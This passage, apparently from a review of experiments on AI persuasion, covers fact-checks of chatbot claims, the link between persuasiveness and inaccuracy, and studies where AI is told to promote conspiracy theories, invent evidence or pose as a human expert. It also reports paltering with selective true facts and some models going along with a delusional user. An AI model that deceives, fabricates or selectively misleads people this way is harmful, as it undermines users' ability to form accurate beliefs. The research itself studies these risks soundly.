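The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it does not show whether an AI that sent 294 words after a 90-second pause would have kept its whole advantage or lost, say, half of it. This matters for autonomy because a pause gives the listener time to think without removing any information.

### A chatbot that only asks questions

Researchers can also test the role of facts by building a chatbot that supplies none. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024), Meyer, Enders and colleagues had a chatbot use street epistemology, which means asking people how they came to believe something and how reliable their reasons are. They recruited 2,036 American adults and, for each one, picked a conspiracy theory the person agreed with, preferably one the person had rated close to 8 out of 10.

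One group talked with a chatbot that asked for their reasons for believing the theory and then for their doubts about it. A second group wrote down their doubts without a chatbot, and a third wrote down their reasons, also without a chatbot. A fourth group wrote about their doubts about a statement on food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

Agreement fell significantly in all four groups, even among people who had only listed reasons in favor of a conspiracy theory. No two groups differed significantly, so the experiment did not show that the chatbot worked better than an empty text box.

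Some of the fall is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers picked statements that people had rated highly the first time and had no control group that gave both ratings without reflecting. The researchers attribute the fall to reflection, which may explain part of it. The study found no significant change among the people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, whereas the evidence-based conversations described earlier did reduce belief in such a group.

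Meyer and colleagues argue that their method "respects individual autonomy and avoids manipulation". This claim has some merit, because the participants supply all the reasons themselves, and a chatbot that states no facts can't mislead anyone with an invented one. But a questioner can also steer people by asking only for doubts, which leaves them with a one-sided list, much as if they had read one-sided evidence.

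The method also doesn't seem to work only on false beliefs. Doubts about food statements lowered agreement about as much as doubts about conspiracy theories, and the researchers warn that a chatbot could use the same questions to weaken true beliefs.

### Whether persuasion through facts is rational persuasion

These experiments make a fairly strong, though not conclusive, case that AI persuades people rationally, by giving them facts. In the largest study, AI told to use evidence was more persuasive than AI told to use storytelling or moral appeals. Debunking lost most of its effect when the AI could not use evidence. According to Costello and colleagues, AI canvassers in the Canadian and Polish election experiments also became much less persuasive when they could not use factual claims. These results would be surprising if the conversations worked mainly by exploiting people's emotions.

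These results also count against the idea that people simply take the AI's word. The AI without facts still told believers that their theory was false. If they had deferred to it, they should have changed their minds, but few did.

Costello and colleagues also found in data from their 2024 experiments that the debunking effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in people's scores on a questionnaire about willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. But people answered the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because the AI had changed their minds.

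A fact can persuade someone who hasn't assessed it. *AI out-persuades expert humans* lists three possible reasons why making more claims persuades more people. Each claim may add some weight of its own. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining them.

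Relying on the number of arguments is sometimes reasonable. If an impartial expert can list 20 facts for one side and two for the other, that is evidence for the first side. But an AI instructed to persuade can usually find 20 facts for whichever side it is given, so its long list is weak evidence. In the studies of AI and human persuaders, the total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

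The paper also raises the possibility that long, fast replies leave people less chance to think of objections. A listener given 300 words and a dozen statistics may answer one statistic and leave the rest unchallenged. El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between rational and manipulative AI is difficult to apply here, because every sentence may be relevant and true, but the persuasion would still depend partly on the listener's limited attention.

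Some evidence goes against this explanation. Shorter replies did not weaken debunking. Also, an effect that depended on people's failure to think should fade quickly, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as that of human persuaders. The result from the slowed AI fits both explanations, because the limits took away information and also gave people more time.

An experiment would have to vary the number, strength and pace of claims independently to separate these explanations. An AI could give each participant either five or twenty claims, all true. Independent judges would rate the strength of the claims beforehand, so that the AI could give some groups strong evidence and others facts with little bearing on the question. It could present the claims in long, immediate replies, or a few at a time with an invitation to object to each. Another group would get five claims chosen to answer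 the reasons its members had given.

| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| People weigh each claim | Strong claims persuade far more than weak ones, and extra weak claims add little |
| A longer list is likelier to contain the right argument | Five claims chosen for the person work about as well as twenty others |
| People treat the number as a sign of strength | Twenty weak claims work nearly as well as twenty strong ones, and better than five strong ones |
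| People lack room to object | A slower pace with invitations to object weakens the effect, especially for weak claims |

For debunking, Costello and colleagues similarly propose varying the amount of evidence more finely, along with its selection, sourcing and framing, and measuring whether people have heard the AI's arguments before. Such a study would need much larger groups than *Just the Facts* had, because detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people. Several explanations could also be true at once. For example, a voter who knows a lot about housing might weigh each claim about rents but be impressed by the number of claims about fishing quotas.

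## Fact-checks of what the AI said, and whether listeners noticed

If much of the persuasion comes from factual claims, it matters whether they are true. A listener who hears 20 claims in nine minutes can't check many of them, so researchers have checked them afterwards using the transcripts.

### How researchers check the claims

For the 2024 debunking experiments, Costello and colleagues gave 128 of the AI's claims to a professional fact-checker. Hackenburg and colleagues used language models to check claims from their experiments on British politics, because the AI sent 668,823 messages, too many to check by hand. GPT-4o extracted the checkable claims, which would include "Rents in Manchester rose by a fifth" but not "everyone deserves a decent home". A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), gave a short reason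 and linked to its sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

To test this method, the two professional fact-checkers who had counted the claims in 198 messages also scored them. The average of their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model's scores correlated with one professional's at 0.84 and the other's at 0.69, at least as well as the professionals' scores correlated with each other (about 0.67). Some disagreement is unavoidable. For example, two careful people might give scores of 70 and 40 to a claim that crime has fallen for ten years if it is right about burglary but wrong about fraud.

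A high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent bias. If the model scored everything 10 points lower than the professionals did, the correlation would stay the same, but a claim the professionals scored at 55 would get 45 and count as inaccurate. The test is therefore better evidence for comparisons between conditions than for any single percentage.

The choice of messages also limits the test. The researchers picked messages whose accuracy ranged evenly from very low to very high, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with ordinary messages, most of which are fairly accurate. All 198 came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test did not cover GPT-4.5 or the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which produced some of the most worrying results. The checker was also a version of GPT-4o, so it may have made some of the same mistakes as the model it was checking, although web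 search should have reduced this problem.

### How accurate the claims were

In the debunking sample, the fact-checker rated 127 of the 128 claims true (99.2%), one misleading and none false. A sample of this size can miss rare errors. When none of *n* claims is false, a rough upper limit for the true rate of false claims is 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 2.3%, so the result is compatible with one false claim in every 50.

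In the experiments on British politics, the model rated 81% of claims accurate, and the average score was 77. This doesn't show that AI became less truthful between 2024 and 2025. The debunking AI argued mostly against false theories, and people had already collected plenty of evidence against them. The political AI had to argue for whichever of 707 positions it was given, and some of them may have had little good evidence behind them. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested some very small models, and they counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, which is an easier standard to meet than "true".

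Accuracy varied a lot between models. Among open models with the same post-training, each tenfold increase in computation raised the share of accurate claims by about 5.0 percentage points (2.3 to 7.8). Among commercial models, size didn't reliably predict accuracy. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, roughly the same share as for a far smaller open model. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points more accurate.

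Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* that in election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, AI arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than AI arguing for the other side. Waldron (2026) notes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University article, that the claims were mostly accurate on average.

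An automated fact-checker with a left-wing bias could produce this difference by itself. The researchers therefore compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers and had politically balanced groups of laypeople rate the claims. The laypeople's ratings showed the same difference, which makes a biased checker a less likely explanation, though laypeople may judge obscure statistics poorly.

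Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers, pointed out that the result matches a common finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information than those on the left. The AI may have learned its inaccurate claims from such posts. In comments quoted by Nature Asia, Vargiu and Nai similarly blame imbalances in what the models "know", and note that the errors occurred even though the AI was explicitly told to remain truthful. But three elections are too few to separate the effect of being on the right from that of particular candidates, some of whom may make more false statements for an AI to repeat.

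The less accurate side was sometimes more persuasive. In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. But in Canada, the AI arguing for Poilievre raised his share of intended votes by more than the AI arguing for Carney raised Carney's.

### More persuasive and less accurate

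Hackenburg and colleagues found that several methods of making AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the most persuasive of the eight strategies, cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Under similar instructions, GPT-4.5 was 12 to 16 points more accurate in the latter experiment, so small differences between models tested in different experiments mean little.

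| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 pp |
| Post-training to select persuasive replies, open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 pp |
| Post-training to imitate persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 pp |
| Ten times as much computation, open models | +1.8 points | +5.0 pp |

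The last row shows that persuasion doesn't have to reduce accuracy, since larger models with the same post-training were better at both. Accuracy seems to fall when developers or users push a given model to be more persuasive. David Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making claims up. This would also explain why larger models do better, since they probably have more facts to draw on.

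In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, 30.0% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0% across conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues reported 29.7% rather than 30.0% in their July 2025 preprint. Of all claims, 19% were inaccurate. The 16.0% average is lower, probably because it weights every conversation equally and conversations with many claims tended to be less accurate.

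These percentages understate the difference, because the most persuasive conversations also contained four times as many claims. Multiplying the averages gives a rough count of what a listener heard:

| | Most persuasive conversations | Average conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Inaccurate claims | about 7 | about 1 |
| Accurate claims | about 16 | about 5 |

Listeners in the most persuasive conversations therefore heard about three times as many true claims as usual and about seven times as many false ones. The researchers didn't measure which claims listeners remembered and believed, so it's unclear whether they ended up better informed.

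### Whether false claims cause the extra persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the AI persuades people by making many claims, and that its errors are a by-product. The other possibility is that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, since an AI can make an invented statistic as striking as it likes.

One experiment compared a large open model, Llama 3.1-405B, instructed to use fabricated information with the same model under the ordinary instruction to use facts. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not increase (the estimate was a fall of 0.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 1.7 to a rise of 0.3). This is a weak test because the two groups of listeners heard almost the same number of false claims. In a conversation with 20 claims, the difference would be half a claim. The experiment therefore can't show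 how persuasive the model would be if it made many more false claims.

The researchers also compared all the conditions in each experiment with a regression:

average attitude change = *a* + *b* × (total claims) + *c* × (inaccurate claims)

Here *b* is the change in persuasion associated with one more accurate claim, and *c* is the difference in that change when the claim is inaccurate. If false claims were more persuasive than true ones, *c* would be positive, but it was never significantly above zero. In the last experiment, which tested only commercial models, *b* was 0.31 and *c* was −0.30, so an extra accurate claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion and an extra inaccurate one with almost none.

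The regression has its own weakness because the researchers did not randomly assign how many errors the AI made, and models that make more errors may also argue badly in other ways. In part of the first experiment, which included some very small models, *c* was −3.45. Taken literally, this would mean that each false claim reduced persuasion by more than two points. More likely, the smallest models both got facts wrong and wrote poor arguments.

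Even if the errors are a by-product, they may still persuade people as much as true claims do. If each of the seven or so false claims in the most persuasive conversations added 0.30 points, the average for all claims in these experiments, they would account for about two of the 15.9 points. A developer could then replace them with true claims without making the AI less persuasive, but only deleting them would make it slightly less persuasive. A campaign that cares only about winning would therefore have little reason to delete them.

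### Whether listeners noticed

After the conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, listeners rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". The researchers used a similar automated method to check the claims of both human and AI persuaders. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with listeners' sense that they had been lied to, which means that one measure accounted for 0.25% of the variation in the other.

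Errors in measurement make correlations look weaker than they are, and both measures here are noisy. A standard formula corrects for this:

true correlation ≈ observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is real rather than noise. If both measures had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for noise would raise the correlation from 0.05 to 0.10 (0.05 ÷ 0.5). Noise alone is therefore unlikely to be obscuring a strong ability to spot false claims.

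Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Persuasion was also about equally associated with both. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion between groups of persuaders, while the number of all claims accounted for 89%. In the last of the British experiments, by contrast, an extra inaccurate claim went with almost no additional persuasion. The studies used different models and analyses, and neither randomly assigned whether a claim was true. A direct test would give two groups the same message except for one figure, such as a rent increase of 12% for one group and 21% for the other.

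Listeners could easily miss such a change, since nothing in the sentence gives it away. Those who did notice an error may have thought it was an honest mistake. The participants had agreed to a conversation, not a fact-checking test, and might have done much better with a search engine and a reason to use it, though few people look up every figure in an ordinary conversation.

This result is a problem for the view that AI persuades people rationally by giving them facts. The listeners could judge whether a statistic, if true, supported the conclusion, but they apparently couldn't judge whether it was true. People can make up for this by relying on the source, if they trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones. But in this study, listeners' suspicion barely varied with accuracy, even though some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.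 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the AI.

### True claims, a fair selection and an accurate belief

An AI that says only true things may still leave its listener with a less accurate belief if it chooses them unfairly. In Waldron's article, Rand says that arguments built on accurate claims can mislead by omission.

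Suppose ten towns lowered their speed limits and injuries fell in four of them. We would expect injuries to fall in two-thirds of towns if lower limits work, and in one-third by chance if they don't. By Bayes' rule, each town where injuries fell doubles the odds that lower limits work, and each of the other six halves them. A listener starts out 50% confident that lower limits work, which is odds of 1 to 1.

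| What the AI tells the listener | Claims that are true | Odds afterwards | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries fell in these four towns | 4 of 4 | 2⁴ = 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The results from all ten towns | 10 of 10 | 2⁴ ÷ 2⁶ = 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The results from all ten towns, with one failure reported as a success | 9 of 10 | 2⁵ ÷ 2⁵ = 1 to 1 | 50% |

Suppose lower limits don't work. A fact-checker would give a perfect score to the AI that mentioned only the four successes, even though it would raise the listener's confidence in a false claim from 50% to 94%. The AI that made an error would get a lower score but leave the listener no worse off.

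The listener mistakenly treats the four towns as if the AI had picked them at random. If they knew that the AI had looked at ten towns and would mention every success, they could infer that the other six had failed, and their belief should fall to 20%. If they knew only that the AI would always find four successes somewhere, the four towns would be no evidence, and their belief should stay at 50%. To protect themselves, they would have to ask how many towns had tried it, which is hard to think of while an AI is listing one real success after another.

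The fact-checks in these studies scored claims one at a time, so they couldn't detect this kind of omission. Telling an AI to persuade is also close to telling it to select facts one-sidedly. Researchers could measure how one-sided the selection is by having experts from both sides list the most important considerations beforehand, then counting how many from each list the AI mentioned. They could check listeners' final beliefs by asking questions with known answers, such as how many of the ten towns had fewer injuries. Someone who had heard only about the four successes would probably guess too high.

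## Experiments in which the AI argues for the false side

An AI that argues only against false theories will make its listeners' beliefs more accurate whether they weigh its evidence or simply accept what it says, so a fall in belief doesn't show which they did. Researchers can learn more by having the same AI also argue for the false side and comparing how far people's beliefs move in each direction.

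*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an early experiment that used written explanations instead of conversations. Participants rated news headlines before and after reading an AI's explanation. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones, leaving people's ratings 14 percentage points less accurate than before.

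### People who had not made up their minds

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue both for and against conspiracy theories. They released the paper in January 2026 with three studies and later added a fourth, bringing the total sample to 3,996 American adults.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons both for believing it and for doubting it. A language model checked that the answers expressed real uncertainty, and anyone who failed the check got one more try. The researchers kept only people who then rated the theory between 25 and 75 on the 0–100 scale. They randomly assigned half of them to an AI that argued for the theory and the other half to one that argued against it. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence for either side, except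 in Study 3.

Studying unsure people makes the two directions comparable. Someone who rates a theory at 90 can fall by 90 points but rise by only 10, so an AI arguing against it would look more persuasive even if it argued no better. Someone at 50 can move equally far either way. Believers and skeptics also differ in many other respects, any of which could explain a difference in persuasion if the researchers had instead sent believers to the debunking AI and skeptics to the promoting AI.

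### Calculating the truth advantage

In Study 1, the AI was a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Study 2 repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o. In Study 3, the researchers also told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. Treating the conspiracy theories as false, the truth advantage is:

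truth advantage = fall after debunking − rise after promotion

| AI | Rise | Fall | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without most safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | −1.5 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | +1.0 point |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | +6.4 points |

The Study 2 figures come from the January version of the paper, and the others come from the revision. The revision changed the figures by about 0.2 points at most.

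The truth advantages in Studies 1 and 2 are too small to distinguish from zero. Based on a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, the true value could be between −4 and +1 in Study 1 and between −2 and +4 in Study 2, so a large truth advantage is very unlikely in either.

None of the studies had a group that talked about something unrelated, so the calculation can't remove changes that would have happened anyway. If belief drifts down by one point on its own, the fall looks one point too large and the rise one point too small, which inflates the truth advantage by two points. Belief drifted down by 1.4 points in the control group of *Just the Facts*, although its members were believers. The same drift would reduce the truth advantage in Study 3 from 6.4 points to 3.6.

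Some of the theories may be true. For example, some participants chose the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. If a theory is true, an AI arguing for it is on the accurate side, and classifying it as arguing for the false side would pull the estimated persuasive advantage of truth towards zero.

### How people rated the AI that misled them

After the conversation in Study 1, people gave better ratings to the AI that had argued for the conspiracy theory.

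| Rating | AI arguing for the theory | AI arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in trust in AI (1–7 scale) | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| New information (1–10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The differences are modest, but all four appeared again with the standard model in Study 2. People rated the two AIs as about equally biased in both studies.

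Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgment while the promoting AI supported it. The arguments for a conspiracy theory may also have been newer to them, especially when the AI could make up evidence. Whatever the cause, people's ratings would be a poor way for a company to tell whether its chatbot was informing or misleading its users.

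### Telling the AI to be accurate

An automated fact-checker scored the AI's claims on the 0–100 accuracy scale used in the experiments on British politics. The table gives the average scores from the January version of the paper.

| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without most safeguards | 70 | 79 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 77 | 89 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 90 | 91 |

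In Study 1, 19.7% of the promoting AI's claims scored below 40, compared with 10.0% of the debunking AI's. The accuracy instruction nearly eliminated this difference and cut the effect of promotion by more than half. Debunking worked about as well as it did without the instruction.

The comparison between Studies 2 and 3 is less reliable than the comparisons within each study, because the researchers did not randomly assign the accuracy instruction. They recruited the two samples separately, and Study 3's participants were about 11 years younger on average. They also did not preregister Study 3 separately, and the revised paper labels that study's results exploratory. But if the people in Study 3 had simply been harder to persuade, debunking should have weakened too.

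About half of the 6.4-point truth advantage in Study 3 seems to have come from the AI failing to argue for the side it was assigned. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really do so, often starting in support and then arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Across all the promotion conversations it rose by an average of 4.6 points, so it must have risen by about 8 points in the others. When Costello and colleagues allowed for these failures, the effect of promotion was 3.2 points smaller than that of debunking (interval 0.2 to 6.1).

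The remaining rise of about 8 points shows that accurate claims can still support a false theory. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements "paltering", as the AI did in the earlier example when it mentioned only the towns where lower speed limits had worked. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations where the AI promoted a theory, belief rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three studies. Nobody randomly assigned accuracy within a study, so these conversations may have concerned theories with more real evidence behind them. But the results make it unlikely that promotion works only through false statements.

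### Models that refuse to promote a theory

In Study 2, GPT-4o with its standard safeguards tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories about as readily as the version without them. In Study 4, the researchers gave similar instructions to four newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 did so in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and explicitly refused in 15.6%.

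Models also differ in other situations that call for disagreement. The Insider's *Чат-боты Grok, ChatGPT-4o и Gemini склонны усиливать бредовые идеи в разговоре* reports an experiment in which researchers gave five models the same scripted 116-message conversation with an increasingly delusional user. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 challenged the delusions, while GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro went along with them.

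A model's refusal to promote false theories can protect people from being misled, but it can also make them look more discerning than they are. Suppose a model can move belief by 12 points in either direction. Told to promote false theories, it does so in 20% of conversations, argues against them in 65% and declines to argue in the rest. The average change in belief is then 0.2 × 12 − 0.65 × 12 = −5.4 points. Debunking lowers belief by 12 points, so the truth advantage is 12 + 5.4 = 17.4 points. All of that advantage comes from the model's behavior, because these listeners are equally persuaded by either side. The protection is also limited, since a person who wanted to spread a false theory could switch to a model that complied.

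People who come to believe a false theory may pass it on. In Study 4, participants imagined writing a public social media post about their theory, both before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five language models judged how strongly each post supported the theory, without knowing which AI the writer had talked to. The researchers combined these ratings:

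sharing score = (support for the theory − 50) × likelihood of sharing

For example, a post rated 80 out of 100 for its support, with a 60% chance of sharing, scores (80 − 50) × 0.6 = 18. If the same person's second post is rated 90, with an 80% chance of sharing, the score rises to 32. The measure separates what people believe from what they would say in public, since someone could become more convinced of a theory and still keep it to themselves. But no one published these posts, so the score can only suggest what people would do with a real audience.

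### Questions with known answers

Researchers can avoid disputes over which conspiracy theories are false by using quiz questions. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

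The last two columns below show each change as a percentage of the largest change possible. For example, people who took the first quiz alone got 29.8% of answers wrong, so Claude's gain of 12.2 points was 41% of the largest possible gain.

| Persuader | Correct when alone | Gain from arguing for the right answer | Loss from arguing for the wrong answer | Share of possible gain | Share of possible loss |
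|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 12.2 pp | 15.1 pp | 41% | 22% |
| Humans | 70.2% | 7.8 pp | 7.8 pp | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 8.3 pp | 17.5 pp | 34% | 23% |

Both AIs lowered accuracy by more percentage points when arguing for wrong answers than they raised it when arguing for right ones. But people already knew most of the answers, so they had many more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. As a share of the answers that could change in each direction, all the persuaders changed more when arguing for the truth. Costello and colleagues avoided this imbalance by choosing people near the middle of the scale.

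Their choice may also have made the truth advantage smaller. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had an AI argue for right or wrong answers to questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, the AI persuaded them about as often when it was wrong as when it was right (a truth advantage of roughly 1 percentage point). The advantage was about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this difference came from people who were confident in a correct answer and kept it.

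On this study's confidence scale, 0% means having no idea which answer is right. A rating of 75 on the conspiracy scale, halfway between uncertain and definitely true, therefore corresponds to 50% confidence. All the participants in the conspiracy studies were at or below that level, where Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage. The results of the conspiracy studies may therefore not hold for people with firm views. But unsure people are an important group to study, because people probably consult an AI most often about things they are unsure of.

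When the AI stated an answer without giving reasons, Jones and colleagues found no truth advantage, even among people with firm views. Conversation may help people notice that a false position is inconsistent, provided they already know enough to test it.

### What equal persuasion means for autonomy

If the same method moves people equally far towards true and false beliefs, its success at debunking doesn't show that people changed their minds because the debunking was true. In Studies 1 and 2, the people whom the AI talked out of a false theory would, on average, have moved about as far towards it if they had been randomly assigned to the AI that argued for it.

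A rough calculation from the quiz experiments suggests that being persuaded by an AI is only weak evidence that the AI is right. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues used to measure the truth advantage, the AI persuaded people who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, being persuaded therefore multiplies the odds that its answer is right by 0.81 ÷ 0.71, or about 1.14. If the AI is equally likely to be right or wrong to begin with, this raises the probability that it is right from 50% to about 53%.

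Listeners may still have considered the evidence, since people can reason well from invented evidence they can't check. Study 3 supports this interpretation, because the false side was much less persuasive when the AI had to avoid inaccurate claims. But if listeners can't tell invented evidence from real evidence, their ability to assess reasons for themselves depends on the AI's honesty. This seriously limits their epistemic autonomy when someone else chooses the AI's instructions.

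One reply is that people had good reason to trust a usually reliable source. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. But when Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked models about fake content and false claims circulating online, several repeated misinformation.

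In the first quiz experiment, participants gained 12.2 points when Claude argued for the right answer and lost 15.1 when it argued for a wrong one. They would therefore break even if it argued for the right answer 15.1 ÷ (12.2 + 15.1), or 55%, of the time. An AI that was right on three-quarters of similar questions would leave them better informed on average. The participants who were misled in the conspiracy studies may therefore have been reasonable to trust the AI, although the consent form had warned them that some information might not be accurate.

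People should trust a source less when it becomes unreliable. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and nobody told participants which answers were correct. In the fifth conversation it still persuaded 89% of them, compared with 90% for an AI that had been right all four times. When participants did learn the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of them on a question they were unsure about, compared with 95% for the AI that had been right. Participants couldn't tell whether the AI was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

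Liu and colleagues found somewhat more caution, even though participants did not need to be told the answers. After people stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its suggestions 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. These participants were paid for accuracy, which may have made them more careful. Unlike most people who ask an AI about an unfamiliar subject, they also already knew enough to recognize that the AI was wrong.

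Another reply is that debunking produced more complete changes of mind. In Study 1, 16% of the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of the promotion group. Promotion more often produced small shifts. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, but persuaded fewer to abandon one more fully. Perhaps some debunking arguments were good enough to settle the question, which would give the truth an advantage that does not show in the averages.

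The scale may explain part of this difference. The debunking group began at 55 on average, so its ratings had slightly more room to fall than to rise. The researchers also examined the distribution only after seeing the data. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that the typical listener could tell which side was true, because 84% of the debunking group moved by less than 40 points.

The correction provides the best evidence that people kept some control over their beliefs. After the promoting AI had finished, the researchers told participants that it might have used false or fabricated information and checked that they understood. Participants then talked with a second AI that had read the conversation, and it rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief ended 5.8 points below its starting level in Study 1 and 3.2 points below in Study 2. People therefore revised the new belief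 easily, at least within minutes, and didn't cling to it to avoid admitting they had been fooled.

People who reason well would respond this way, but so would people who believe whichever AI spoke last. The correction also came with the researchers' authority and an explicit warning, which a misled user normally wouldn't get. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly varying whether the second AI gives strong or weak rebuttals while keeping the warning the same. If weak rebuttals lowered belief as much as strong ones, people would be responding to the warning or to the AI's authority. If strong rebuttals worked much better, that would be good evidence that people were reassessing the reasons.

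## Experiments that reveal or hide who is speaking and why

Participants in the conspiracy experiments learned only after the AI had finished that it might have misled them. Before a conversation, most people in the main studies knew that they would talk with an AI but not what it would try to do. This was also true of the US election experiment, although Nature Asia reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Voters who know that a campaign runs the chatbot could therefore be harder to persuade than these participants.

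### An AI presented as a human

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they would talk with an AI and others that they would talk with an "expert". Everyone actually talked with GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. The researchers also randomly assigned whether it wrote in a human-like style. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

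Not everyone believed the cover story. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out of the "expert" group (47.5%, compared with 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that dropouts had not changed their minds. The label presented the partner as both human and an expert, so the experiment can't show whether those two traits had opposite effects that canceled out.

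A later experiment did find a difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, studied 554 British and American adults who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Some knew they were debating an AI, while others thought their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and 12.9 with the human label, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the gap.

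The gap may also come partly from whom the researchers excluded. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 182 in the human-label group. The people removed may have been harder to persuade in general. If the researchers had kept them and none had changed their minds, the group's average fall would have been (182 × 12.9) ÷ 269, or 8.7 points, less than two points larger than the fall with the AI label. Still, neither experiment suggests that debunking depends on people knowing they are talking with an AI.

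### AI labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), and 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). Older participants reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

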